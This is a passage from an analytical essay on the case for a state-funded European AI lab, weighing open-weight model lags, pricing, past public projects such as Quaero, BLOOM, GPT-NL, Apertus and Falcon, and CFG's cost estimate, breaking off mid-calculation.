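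Moonshot is also a private company with domestic rivals, so its success is better evidence that Europe could produce a near-frontier lab on a moderate budget than that seven governments could run one.

Europe's best example, Mistral, is also private. It has shown that a European company can build and release large general-purpose models, but it has not reached the frontier. None of its models was among those Artificial Analysis named as the frontier in August. Its latest large model, Large 4, came out in October and did not make the top three in November.

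A different reply is that a new European lab should start small and specialised, an approach the AI researcher Ross Taylor argues for, rather than begin by competing on size. A team can test a new training method on a small model for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier run, and needs large sums only if the method works. A model for one field, such as speech or chemistry, can also be very good at its task without the breadth that makes frontier models so expensive.

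SPRIND's competition follows a similar logic. Its ten teams have been working since July, and the agency describes its approach as a bet "on the race not on the horse" (SPRIND). Jano Costard, who leads SPRIND's competitions, said the global race is moving too fast for Europe to wait for new competitors to appear (TechCentral.ie's *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort* (2026)). If renting an H100 costs 2.50 euros an hour, a team that received the full 25 million euros and spent it all on compute would get 10 million GPU-hours, slightly more than the example training run needs. The billion euros that each finalist may try to raise would buy 400 million GPU-hours, or four years of EFAI's allowance.

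So starting small postpones the need for larger sums. It makes failures cheap, which partly answers the worry about waste, but a team whose method works must still find the compute to apply it to a large model. A lab that stays specialised may succeed without ever building a frontier model, and critics could welcome that. Another commenter at Silicon Continent, who opposes a state-backed rival to OpenAI, would rather encourage companies like ElevenLabs and the defence company Helsing, which do something different from the big labs.

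EFAI's hope of going "beyond large language models" is a bolder version of the same idea. If the next advance comes from a new method, today's leaders have less of a head start. CFG argues that a non-profit is well placed to look for one, because companies under pressure to release products have less reason to try unfamiliar approaches. But EFAI intends to practise open science. If it published a method that worked and improved with more compute, an American company with a hundred times as many chips could be the first to build a frontier model with it, and Europe might still depend on that company for the product.

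At least one early advocate, who co-wrote a "CERN for AI" proposal, said in a comment at Silicon Continent that they had "definitely moved away from a publicly-funded effort" to compete directly at the frontier. They gave little explanation, but they still want Europe to build more compute. A writer of the newsletter's essay on AI competition told another reader that they did not want to compete at the frontier either, and that one of their strategies was for Europe to stay several tiers behind it.

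## Is a model behind the frontier worth paying for?

A publicly funded lab could aim for a model behind the frontier. In *Three theses on AI value capture*, the economist Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo doubt that public money could produce a frontier model, and propose that Europe and other "middle powers" jointly fund an open-weight model that stays one or two tiers behind. Pieter Garicano and Grimm, writing a few weeks later in the same newsletter, argue that the second-best lab earns almost nothing. Both pairs oppose a European OpenAI, but they disagree about how much a slightly worse model is worth.

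### The case for staying behind

Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo start from the premise that customers can easily switch models. A company's software sends text to a model and gets text back, so the company can move to a rival by changing some settings. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there, but a language model's users have no such reason to stay. Customers also keep the data they use to adapt a model to their work. A lab that raises its prices therefore risks losing customers.

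Open-weight models add to the pressure on prices, since anyone with enough chips can download one and sell access to it. In May Garicano and Saa-Requejo compared MiniMax M2.5, which they call the most used Chinese model, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million output tokens and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25. They think the cheaper model limits what the leading labs can charge. Economists use the term commoditisation when rival products become so alike that sellers can compete only on price. If this happens to AI models, Garicano and Saa-Requejo think most of the gains from AI would go to chip suppliers and to the companies that use AI well, and Europe could prosper without a frontier model.

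A 22-fold price difference suggests that the ceiling on a better model's price is high. Customers will pay up to the open model's price plus whatever the better model's extra ability is worth to them, which for many was evidently more than $20 per million tokens. The difference has since narrowed among the best models. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, released in July, ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in one comparison and cost 40% less. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Claude Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, October 2026).

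Prices per token are also an imperfect guide, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. DeepSeek charged 23% less per output token, but its cost per solved task ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, depending on the test.

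One reader of Garicano and Saa-Requejo's essay drew the opposite conclusion from its forecast that competition will make models cheap. In that case, the reader argued, Europe has no reason to spend money on another model and should back companies that build on the existing ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo answer that the forecast could be wrong. Foreign suppliers might ration access or use it as a weapon, which Washington's order in June soon showed was possible. A single provider might also find a way to lock customers in. A public model would be insurance against both, because it would give customers an alternative. If neither happens, the computers become ordinary infrastructure.

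The model's weights would stay open by default, so that any company could host it and compete on price. CFG's plan would instead close the model as it became more capable.

Garicano and Saa-Requejo call the project "probably affordable". They note that private investors put $12.4 billion into AI in China in 2025, less than a twentieth of the American figure. That total is only a loose guide, since it covers a whole industry and leaves out state money. Training compute is a more direct measure. In Epoch AI's data, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored slightly higher and took about eleven times as many, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. At the chip speed assumed earlier, Kimi K2.5 needed about 4 million GPU-hours, or 4% of EFAI's yearly allowance. Experiments and failed runs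 would add to that, but compute would not rule the project out.

However, the expense would recur, as it does at the frontier. The essay describes how EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner, spent all its revenue from the machine on staying ahead and needed a rescue by 1980. The essay presents this as a warning about the leading AI labs, but a public lab would also have to keep paying for new models, with little or no revenue.

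### Small differences and large payoffs

Pieter Garicano and Grimm reply that a slightly worse model can be worth much less. In lawsuits, financial trading, job applications and competition between firms, a tiny advantage may decide who gets nearly everything. Better models can also do things that older ones cannot. GPT-4, for example, could not have solved any of the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, however many prompts it was given.

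Suppose the frontier model does a job 5% better than the next one. For a firm that translates manuals, the benefit might rise in proportion to quality, making the frontier model worth 100 euros a job and the other 95. The second lab can win this customer by charging a little over 5 euros less.

Now suppose two firms use AI to write rival bids for a contract worth 10,000 euros, and the better bid usually wins. With the same model, each wins half the time. If one firm switches to the weaker model, its chance might fall to 10%, and the switch would cost it, on average,

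(50% − 10%) × €10,000 = €4,000

a bid. The firm would refuse the weaker model even as a gift, unless the frontier model cost more than 4,000 euros a bid. In the first market a cheap open model keeps prices down, and in the second it hardly does.

Pieter Garicano and Grimm cite Mistral as evidence that real markets resemble the second case. They wrote in June that the revenue Mistral had reported earlier in the year was less than 1% of Anthropic's current revenue. The different dates make Mistral look somewhat smaller than it was, because Anthropic expected its revenue to more than double between the first and second quarters, from $4.8 billion to $10.9 billion. Comparing the same period would probably still put Mistral at only a percent or two of Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic also had far more capital and computing power, so model quality doesn't explain the whole gap. Mistral was also well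 below second place, so its revenue is weak evidence about what a lab just behind the leaders could earn.

High revenue does not mean high profit, and on this point the evidence favours Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about $559 million for the second quarter, or 5% of revenue, and a return to losses later in the year. Open models have also found many users. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts them, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 beats it on their combined test score.

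Whether a model behind the frontier is worth paying for depends largely on the work. Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that uses AI to look for fraud. Officials must justify every adverse decision in law and deal with appeals, and a better model would not remove that bottleneck. Much of public administration is similar, so a second-tier model could keep many offices running if they lost access to frontier models. Even where firms compete, the harm from using a weaker model depends on what their rivals use. Two French firms that both move to a weaker model are no worse off against each other, but both lose ground to an American competitor that keeps the better one.

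If Pieter Garicano and Grimm are right about revenue, a second-tier European lab could not cover its costs. That is a serious problem for a company or for a state that hopes to recover its investment. It is a weaker objection to the proposal for a shared open model, which would help users by lowering prices and giving them a fallback, though taxpayers would have to fund each new version.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

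The closer free, open models are to closed ones, the better they already serve the purpose of a state-funded model. Recent estimates put them about two to ten months behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives one of the shorter estimates of the lag between open and closed models. It compares each open model with the first publicly available closed model that scored as high on an index of tests. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

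Epoch AI put the average gap in general ability at four months from January to May. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that its October estimate for cybersecurity alone was six to seven months. The best open model in cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between OpenAI models from March (157) and April (162). The leaders had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

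CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a chart that uses Artificial Analysis scores, puts the gap at 2.2 months.

The choice of tests explains most of this disagreement. Training to the test works best when the questions are published, and on easy tests every good model scores near the top. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 97% on a public set of mathematics problems, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100%. On a programming test that CAISI had built and kept private, they scored 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 tests, shows a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Private tests may overstate the gap a little, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models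 through outside hosting companies, whose technical faults can lower the scores.

The lag also depends on the measurement date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the unchanged model fell another day behind each day after that. CAISI's test came before any version of Kimi K3 existed. All these figures leave out unreleased closed models.

Researchers disagree about whether the gap between open and frontier models is narrowing. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that open models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model and about five to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the current generation of agents. The analysis of 17 tests found that the gap had widened since January 2025.

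An average across all abilities may be the wrong way to judge a model kept as insurance. Claude Mythos 5, the model the EU most wanted in June, mattered for cybersecurity, where open models are weak. In July the British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. These results were preliminary, but they suggest that a second-tier model would be a better substitute in a tax office than in a bank's security team. A defender whose model is weaker than the attacker's may also miss a flaw that the attacker's model finds.

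### Why pay when others give models away?

Free models reduce the value of the insurance. In the earlier example, a home-grown model was worth 2.5 billion euros a year to a country that otherwise had none. But that country could download Kimi or Ergo. Keep the 5% yearly chance of a cut-off, and suppose a free model would limit the damage from 100 billion euros to 60 billion, and a European one would limit it to 50 billion. The European model is then worth

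5% × (€60 billion − €50 billion) = €0.5 billion

a year, a fifth of the earlier figure. To justify a larger sum, supporters must show that the free models are unsafe or that their developers may stop releasing them.

The security worry is mainly about Chinese models. In an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek's models, CAISI reported security shortcomings and censorship. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but others can download the models and check its findings. A user who runs such a model on their own computers does not have to send data to the developer, and the developer cannot switch it off. The remaining risks are that the model repeats Chinese censorship, writes insecure code or has a hidden flaw that testers miss. Further training can reduce some of these problems far more cheaply than building a new model, but it cannot prove that none are left. Since Amazon released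 Ergo on 1 December, Europeans who distrust Chinese models have also had an American alternative, about three months behind Kimi.

Securing access to future models is a stronger reason to pay. Neither Moonshot nor Amazon is obliged to provide Europe with its next model. If they stopped publishing, a downloaded copy would still work, but it would fall further behind every month. Chinese developers may also depend on the American labs. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their outputs. If the accusation is right and American labs find a way to prevent distillation, the free Chinese models could fall further behind the frontier just when Europe needed them.

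A government could wait to train its own model until the free releases stopped. It would then need staff and computers at short notice, which would be hard to get if public purchasing stayed as slow as it has been for the gigafactories. The supply argument therefore supports keeping a capable team and some compute in Europe more than it supports training a complete new model every year while good ones are free.

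### Rules to buy European

A lab that struggles to win customers may ask the state to reserve some for it. Pieter Garicano and Grimm object to a "Buy European Tech Act" if it means buying worse models. Public bodies would get less useful answers and more security flaws, and those losses would not appear in the lab's budget.

The think tank CERRE warns in *Charting a European path to competitiveness* (2026) that, in the longer term, a Europe that excludes foreign technology could end up in a "cul-de-sac", with products that cannot compete in the rest of the world. But CERRE also regards political risk as real. In the short run, it sees a conflict between spreading technology quickly, even if most of it is foreign, and managing the danger of relying on foreign technology.

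Supporters of such rules answer that early orders give a young supplier revenue and a chance to learn from its users. One advocate of European digital sovereignty, commenting on Pieter Garicano and Grimm's essay, wrote that the movement expects to use American technology for a long time and wants European products alongside it. The same reader questioned whether competition would stop foreign labs from overcharging, calling it "A BIG IF". This is a reasonable case for buying some European AI, but not for making a hospital use a worse model.

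If switching is as easy as Luis Garicano and Saa-Requejo believe, public bodies could use the best model available and move to a European one only if they were cut off. They would have to test the switch beforehand, and a European provider would need enough spare chips to serve all of them at once. Governments could pay for that reserve capacity through a purchasing rule and leave each public body free to choose its everyday model.

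## How have earlier state-backed projects fared?

A government that runs a lab or pays for reserve capacity has to manage a large technology project, and critics say governments have a poor record of doing so. They usually cite Quaero, a Franco-German search-engine project of the 2000s that never produced a rival to Google. Publicly funded European language models since then have had smaller budgets and more modest aims. Few people use them, but hardly any of the models were meant to reach the frontier.

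### Quaero and Theseus

In 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, compared Quaero, a Franco-German search engine project, with Airbus and said Europe must "take up the global challenge of the American giants Yahoo! and Google". A 2024 essay by Air Street Press, which argued for a European model two years later, treats Quaero as the typical failed government technology project. According to the essay, Quaero had about 400 million euros, far too little to challenge Google, and the French and German teams began to clash within a year. Air Street Press calls a "sovereign LLM" a more expensive version of the same mistake. Pieter Garicano and Grimm add that governments had discontinued both Quaero and its German offshoot, Theseus, by 2013.

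The critics are right that the Franco-German partnership collapsed. It ended in December 2006, when the two countries' researchers went in different directions, according to CORDIS's *EU clears state aid for German multimedia search engine project*. France kept the name Quaero and Germany started Theseus. Buziaulane's blog post *BPN 1035 EC authorises aid QUAERO* (2008) blames two project managers, one from the media company Bertelsmann and one from the electronics group Thomson, who could not work together. The official explanation was that the two sides had different priorities. Air Street Press writes that the French wanted multimedia search and the Germans wanted text search, but CORDIS describes Theseus as a multimedia search engine too, so the disagreement was probably more complicated.

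The critics are less convincing about what Quaero was meant to build. The European Commission (2008), which had to approve France's aid, described a research programme on the automatic processing of multimedia content. The partners would develop software to make speech, music, images and video searchable. Thomson, which led the 23 partners, hoped to sell the results mainly to internet-television operators, content distributors and film studios. Chirac's aim of building a rival to Google had therefore largely disappeared from the project before France paid most of the money, although the press still presented Quaero as a rival when the aid was approved in March 2008. DW's *I Search, Therefore I Am* (2008) is one example, and Mail & Guardian's *France to give €99m to search-engine project* (2008) mentions both the Google rival and the specialist customers.

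France contributed 99 million euros to Quaero, and the partners paid about the same. Theseus also cost about 200 million euros, half of it from the German economics ministry (BMWi). A ministry brochure called Theseus the federal government's largest information technology research project. Air Street Press gives Quaero's cost as 400 million euros, which matches the total for both programmes, including the companies' own money. Taxpayers paid about 200 million of that. Google spent about 2.8 billion dollars on research and development in 2008 alone, so the critics' point about scale holds with either figure.

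Quaero did produce software that people used. Exalead, a French search company in the consortium, built a tool that finds spoken words in audio and video, and the French presidency and the broadcaster France 24 put it on their websites. Virgin Radio became a customer of another partner's service for capturing radio broadcasts. These products were useful, but they did nothing to reduce Europe's dependence on Google.

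Theseus had the bolder written aim. CORDIS reported in 2007 that the programme would try to build the world's most advanced multimedia search engine, but it did not build one. In its final assessment, a foreword in *Towards the Internet of Services* (Wahlster, Grallert and colleagues, 2014), the ministry instead judged Theseus as a programme to develop technology for online services, and called the results "extremely positive". It listed over 130 prototypes, 800 scientific papers, 50 patents and similar rights, and five new companies. The ministry was assessing its own spending, and a count of prototypes does not show whether anyone bought the products. If the five companies were the only lasting result, taxpayers spent 20 million euros on each.

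Theseus ended in 2012 after its planned five years, and Quaero was funded for five years too, so "discontinued" is also misleading in suggesting that governments gave up early. The more relevant warning for EFAI, which has seven governments, is that two governments and their companies could not agree on a research programme. Quaero shows that a president's description of a project can differ greatly from what its staff are paid to do.

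### Europe's public language models

BLOOM was the first large language model that European public money helped to build. About a thousand volunteer researchers, coordinated by the company Hugging Face, released it in July 2022. They wanted an open, multilingual model as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 that outsiders could study. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages. France provided about 3 million euros' worth of time on a public supercomputer, and the training took roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours.

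The team achieved what it set out to do. Scientists used BLOOM to study bias, multilingual training and the energy use of large models, and the financial data company Bloomberg followed BLOOM's design for its own model. But BLOOM was weak as a product. GPT-3 had come out two years earlier, and OpenAI's improved versions of it performed better in English. The volunteers had organised a temporary research workshop, so no lab remained to build the next model.

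The Dutch project GPT-NL has a narrower purpose. TNO's *The Netherlands starts realisation GPT-NL, its own open AI-language model* (2023) promised a model for universities, researchers and government, with more transparency and better protection of personal data. TNO, a public research organisation, builds it with the Netherlands Forensic Institute and SURF, which provides computing for Dutch universities. The government pledged 13.5 million euros. According to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), the team trained on 88 H100 chips, going through about 540 billion tokens three times, at a month and a half each time:

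88 chips × 24 hours × 45 days × 3 ≈ 285,000 GPU-hours

EFAI's planned allowance would cover that in about a day.

TNO's progress report, *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026), says GPT-NL outperforms older models such as GPT-3 at some tasks, including summarising, but that is a low bar in 2026. The first five trials had no independent customers. The Dutch interior ministry paid for three, and TNO and the forensic institute, two of the model's builders, ran the other two, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026). The GPT-NL team planned to have ten trials by spring. At the end of June, CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) listed only four participating organisations, including the Dutch national library, which had just joined, and said a public version was expected at the end of the year.

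Under TNO's "Copilot, unless" rule, its staff normally use Microsoft's AI assistant. TNO is testing GPT-NL for the exceptions, such as work with classified or private documents. For such work, a model that runs entirely on an organisation's own computers is useful even if it is much less capable. But staff could also run a downloaded Chinese or American model on those computers, so GPT-NL needs another advantage.

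GPT-NL's main advantage is legal. The team believes its paid licence with the association of Dutch news publishers is the first such agreement with all of a country's major publishers. Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) reports that France's privacy regulator revised its guidance in light of the project's experience. Privacy First is a campaign group that runs the Dutch Privacy Awards, in which GPT-NL won recognition. Other developers can learn from the licence and the revised guidance, whatever happens to the model.

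Critics have used GPT-NL as evidence against much larger projects. Stevens (2026), in *Europe's AI Trap*, notes that it is not a competitive frontier system, but its makers told Privacy First that they never intended it to be one. Stevens argues more convincingly that Europe pays to start projects but not to grow them. Lokke Moerel, a law professor who advised the team, makes a similar point in the progress report, saying that the Netherlands often finds the initial money but much less for the next step. The project is also less open than originally promised. Users must request the trained parameters, and the subsidy conditions require the project to charge enough to cover its running costs.

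OpenEuroLLM is larger, with 20 partners and a budget of 37.4 million euros, according to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM*. It is meant to produce open models for all the EU's official languages and get European businesses to use them (Strategic Technologies for Europe Platform's *OpenEuroLLM*). In its first year the project released data and small reference models, as OpenEuroLLM (2026) reported in March. Each model has 2 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, which takes about a ten-thousandth of the computing needed for the 100-billion-parameter example model. The promised main models were still in preparation in December 2025, so it is too early to know whether businesses will want them.

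The European Commission's translation department took a quicker route by further training Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and in July 2026 it released a model for all 24 official EU languages (Slator, 2026). If the aim is good coverage of European languages, a government may not need a lab that trains its own large models.

### Apertus and the limits of compute

Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, shows how much a public team can achieve with a good supercomputer. Two federal universities, in Zurich and Lausanne, built it with the national supercomputing centre. They published the training data and code as well as the parameters so that anyone could inspect the model completely. They left text out of the training data if it came from websites that had asked AI companies not to collect it. The research programme behind Apertus had an initial grant of 20 million Swiss francs,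 plus free computing time. The telecoms company Swisscom offers the model to businesses, and researchers can use it freely.

The larger version has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

6 × (70 billion) × (15 trillion) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model released about five months later that scored only a little below GPT-5. Apertus performed far below GPT-5. Its developers compared it mainly with other fully open models and older open-weight ones, and it did well in those comparisons.

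So a state can supply enough compute for a near-frontier model and still get one that is far behind. Part of the difference arose because the Swiss team chose to accept data restrictions that its competitors did not. Moonshot also used a design in which each token passes through only a small part of the model, so it could train on about twice as much text with the same amount of compute. It then put much more work into training the model to reason and use tools. A lab such as EFAI could hire people who know these methods, but it could not acquire that knowledge through extra GPU-hours alone.

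Even supporters of public AI criticise this record. In *Airbus for AI*, Tan, Jackson and colleagues (2025) describe a "fragmented landscape of publicly-funded models that are not actually being used". They blame bureaucracy, a lack of risk capital, fear of lawsuits and too little experience of developing products. They wrote this a month before the Swiss model Apertus came out, and acknowledged that the Swiss programme had some public-sector users. They propose a much larger public company, whereas critics conclude that governments should stop.

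### South Korea and the United Arab Emirates

In August 2025 South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build home-grown models that reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. It planned to spend about 530 billion won (roughly 330 million euros), much of it on computing. Like SPRIND, the ministry drops teams during the competition, but it started with large companies such as LG, SK Telecom and the internet company Naver, which already had customers, engineers and earlier models.

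The first assessment, in January 2026, eliminated two teams instead of the planned one. Naver's cloud company failed the ministry's test of independence because it had used a trained image-processing component from China's Alibaba. The AI unit of the games company NC was also eliminated. The ministry kept LG, SK Telecom and the start-up Upstage, and later let another start-up join. LG's model, K-EXAONE, was among the ten best open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index at the time. That was a respectable result after half a year, though the model was well short of the best closed models.

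Naver's exclusion illustrates a drawback of sovereignty that doesn't appear in the budget. Private labs routinely reuse good open components. A state that forbids this makes its teams spend time and compute rebuilding components they could download, and their versions may be worse.

The United Arab Emirates briefly came closer to the frontier. In September 2023, the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre owned by the Abu Dhabi government, released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters. Training it took about 7 million GPU-hours on computers rented from Amazon. It led Hugging Face's ranking of open models but was still behind GPT-4. The government has not published the full cost, but in 2024 it pledged 300 million dollars to a foundation supporting Falcon and other open models.

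Falcon lost that position because Meta and the Chinese labs were releasing better open models every few months. Europe's usual handicaps do not explain the decline, since the UAE has plenty of money, cheap energy and a government that can decide quickly. The institute's next models were much smaller and competed on efficiency. The largest in the Falcon-H1 family of 2025 had 34 billion parameters. Meanwhile, the Emirati company G42 agreed to build a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI.

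### Which projects failed at their own aims?

Critics and supporters both tend to treat these projects as attempts at the same thing. The table separates the projects' aims from their results.

| Project | Public support | Did it aim for the frontier? | Result against its own aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quaero | €99 million | In Chirac's speeches, but not in the 2008 programme | No rival to Google; some media software in use |
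| Theseus | About €100 million | Yes, in multimedia search | No leading search engine; prototypes and five companies |
| BLOOM | Computing time worth about €3 million | No, it aimed to match GPT-3's size | Achieved |
| GPT-NL | €13.5 million | No | Lawful training data achieved; usefulness still on trial |
| OpenEuroLLM | Public share of a €37.4 million budget | No | Too early to tell |
| Apertus | CHF 20 million programme grant, plus computing time | No | Achieved; modest use |
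| South Korea | About 530 billion won planned | Yes, 95% of the best models' performance | Not reached in the first round |
| Falcon | Total unpublished | Yes, among open models | Achieved in 2023, then lost |

Only Theseus, South Korea's competition and Falcon aimed to lead or nearly match the leaders in their field. Three projects are too few to show that a state-backed lab cannot reach the frontier, and the European language models each had less than a twentieth of the billion euros planned for EFAI's first phase. The better-supported criticism is that governments pay for a first version without securing users or money for the next, as happened with BLOOM and GPT-NL. Falcon quickly lost its lead even though its funding continued.

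The EU will soon have a more direct test. In June 2026, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn won the Commission's Frontier AI Grand Challenge by proposing an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters (Monterie, 2026, *Ai-model met ruim 400 miljard parameters wint Europese ai-competitie*). Since the competition has "frontier" in its name, critics can fairly judge the resulting model by whether it reaches the frontier.

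### Airbus and CERN

Supporters can cite successes such as Airbus, which began in the late 1960s, when European governments saw that their separate aircraft makers could not compete with Boeing and McDonnell Douglas. France and Germany, later joined by Britain and Spain, provided money and committed in advance to buying aircraft. Tan and colleagues want several countries to combine their national AI efforts in a similar company, with one product and managers who answer to customers instead of politicians.

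Airliners and frontier models both cost a great deal to develop before the first sale. In both industries, a few American companies dominate and buyers would like another supplier. But Airbus had more time than a new AI lab would. Its first aircraft, the A300, entered service in 1974, five years after the French and German governments agreed to build it, and was still worth selling. Airbus kept making A300s until 2007. Meta released several versions of Muse Spark between April and September 2026, and a model that arrived five years late would have no buyers.

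Airbus also had few customers, and its founding governments owned some of the most important ones, such as Air France. An airline that buys an aircraft trains its pilots and mechanics on it, so it has a reason to buy the same make again. Businesses can switch AI models much more easily, so an AI version of Airbus would have to keep winning its customers with new products.

Tan and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They advise starting with four labs instead of twenty and building demand for existing open models before spending $2 billion on a frontier model. They also think research consortia, including the proposed "CERN for AI", are uncompetitive because their incentives do not suit product development. EFAI has more in common with the consortia they criticise than with Airbus.

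CERN is a closer match for EFAI. In both, countries share expensive equipment and publish what they find, and neither needs customers. CERN's member states approved its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, in 1994. It started up in 2008 and is still producing results, whereas AI chips fall far behind newer ones within about five years. CERN also has no commercial rivals, because no company can make money from a particle collider, while an AI lab has to compete with some of the richest companies in the world. CERN's main public rival was a larger American collider, which the US Congress cancelled in 1993 after spending about 2 billion dollars.

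The World Wide Web, CERN's most valuable invention for the economy, was a by-product of its physics research. Tim Berners-Lee developed it there, and CERN gave the software away in 1993. The world benefited enormously, but American companies built most of the largest businesses on the web. Its history is a good argument for public research, but gives little reason to expect such research to make Europe less dependent.

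### Choosing the examples

Air Street Press's 2024 essay mentions Quaero, the European cloud project Gaia-X and the EU's semiconductor plan, and refers to a "long history of failed government technology investment". Tan and colleagues mention Airbus, CERN, the European Space Agency and the Human Genome Project. Each side chose its examples after the results were known. Neither has counted all the comparable projects, so the lists don't show how often such projects succeed.

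Even within one industry, different examples can support opposite conclusions about state funding. In the 1960s the French and British governments also paid for Concorde, the supersonic airliner. It was an impressive aircraft, but only 14 flew for airlines, all for Air France and British Airways. Someone deciding in 1969 whether governments should build airliners could not have known whether the result would be more like Concorde or Airbus. Chirac compared Quaero with Airbus, but Airbus's success did not guarantee that Quaero would succeed.

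The projects people remember are also not typical. A failure becomes famous when a president has promised that the project will challenge Google, while a modest success such as Exalead's search tool becomes one of a company's many products and gets little notice. Even a high failure rate would not prove that the money was wasted, because the gain from a success can be much larger than the loss from a failure. Suppose a government spends 100 million euros on each of ten projects and nine produce nothing. If the tenth brings benefits worth 2 billion, the government has doubled its money, but if it brings 500 million, the government has lost half. This reasoning applies better to SPRIND's ten small teams than to a single large lab, where one failure could lose the whole investment.

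A fair count would start from a list made before anyone knew the results, such as the European Commission's decisions on state aid for research, which include Quaero and Theseus. It would record each project's original aims, so that nobody could replace them later, as happened with Theseus. It would also compare these projects with private ones of similar ambition, since most start-ups fail too.

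## What would it cost taxpayers, and who bears the loss?

Earlier projects do not settle how likely a state-funded lab is to succeed, so the cost of failure matters a great deal. The most detailed estimate for a European frontier lab comes from CFG, a supporter of the idea, which calculated in 2024 that a "CERN for AI" would cost 31.5 billion euros over three years. On the assumptions below, a complete failure would lose about 21 billion of that, because the equipment would keep some value. Under the EU's plan for gigafactories, taxpayers could lose at most 10 billion euros, and private investors would bear most of the risk.

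### The 2024 estimate

The largest item is 13 billion euros for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, at 65,000 euros each. The network that connects them costs another 5 billion, and buildings, cooling and power equipment cost 6.5 billion. The remaining 7 billion pays for 3,000 staff at an average of 500,000 euros a year (4.5 billion), electricity (1.5 billion) and other running costs (1 billion). Doubling the cost of electricity would raise the total by only 5%. CFG notes that other proposals for a European lab ranged from 25 billion to 110 billion euros.

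The programme would cost 31.5 billion euros over three years. That is about 0.06% of the EU's economic output in each of those years, which is more than 18 trillion euros, or 70 euros in total per resident. The sum looks larger next to the EU's research spending. The International Center for Future Generations' *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, whose two writers also worked on the paper, puts it at a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. Because the lab would spend its money in three years, its yearly cost would be more than three quarters that of Horizon Europe, which funds every field from cancer to climate. Europe can afford the lab, but if the money came out of the research budget, other scientists would lose a great deal of funding.

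Computing power costs about the same as it did in 2024, but a frontier lab now needs more of it. CFG's plan would have spent 24.5 billion euros on buildings and equipment with the computing power of about a million H100s, or 24,500 euros per H100. By Epoch AI's estimates, xAI's Memphis campus cost about 25,000 euros per H100. At CFG's price, matching Colossus 2 alone would cost 36 billion euros, excluding staff, and matching Meta's Hyperion site as planned for January 2028 would cost about 90 billion. Better chips may lower these costs, but a government that approved CFG's budget today would get a smaller lab, relative to its competitors, than the one CFG described.

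### Chips that lose value

An AI chip can work for many years, but customers pay less to use it as newer chips do the same job with less electricity. Accountants spread the chip's purchase price over its expected useful life and call each year's share depreciation. Large cloud companies usually assume a useful life of five or six years. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that this assumption overstates their profits, because Nvidia replaces its designs every two or three years.

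The table shows the yearly cost of CFG's plan for three possible chip lifetimes. It spreads the 18 billion euros for chips and networking over the chips' lifetime and the 6.5 billion for buildings over 20 years, then adds 2.3 billion a year for staff, electricity and other running costs. It leaves out interest.

| Useful life of the chips | Yearly depreciation | Yearly revenue needed to cover all costs |
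|---|---|---|
| 3 years | €6.3 billion | €8.7 billion |
| 4 years | €4.8 billion | €7.2 billion |
| 6 years | €3.3 billion | €5.7 billion |

Assuming a four-year life, the lab would have to earn 7.2 billion euros a year. Anthropic expected to earn more than that in the second quarter of 2026 alone, but Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, probably earns between a twentieth and a tenth of that amount a year.

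CFG has an answer to this. If the lab fails, it writes, the owners can recover most of the investment in infrastructure by renting the computers to companies and academics. The arithmetic gives that some support. Without the research staff, the computers would cost about 5.7 billion euros a year. If customers used them 80% of the time, the owners would break even at

€5.7 billion ÷ (1 million × 8,760 hours × 80%) ≈ €0.81

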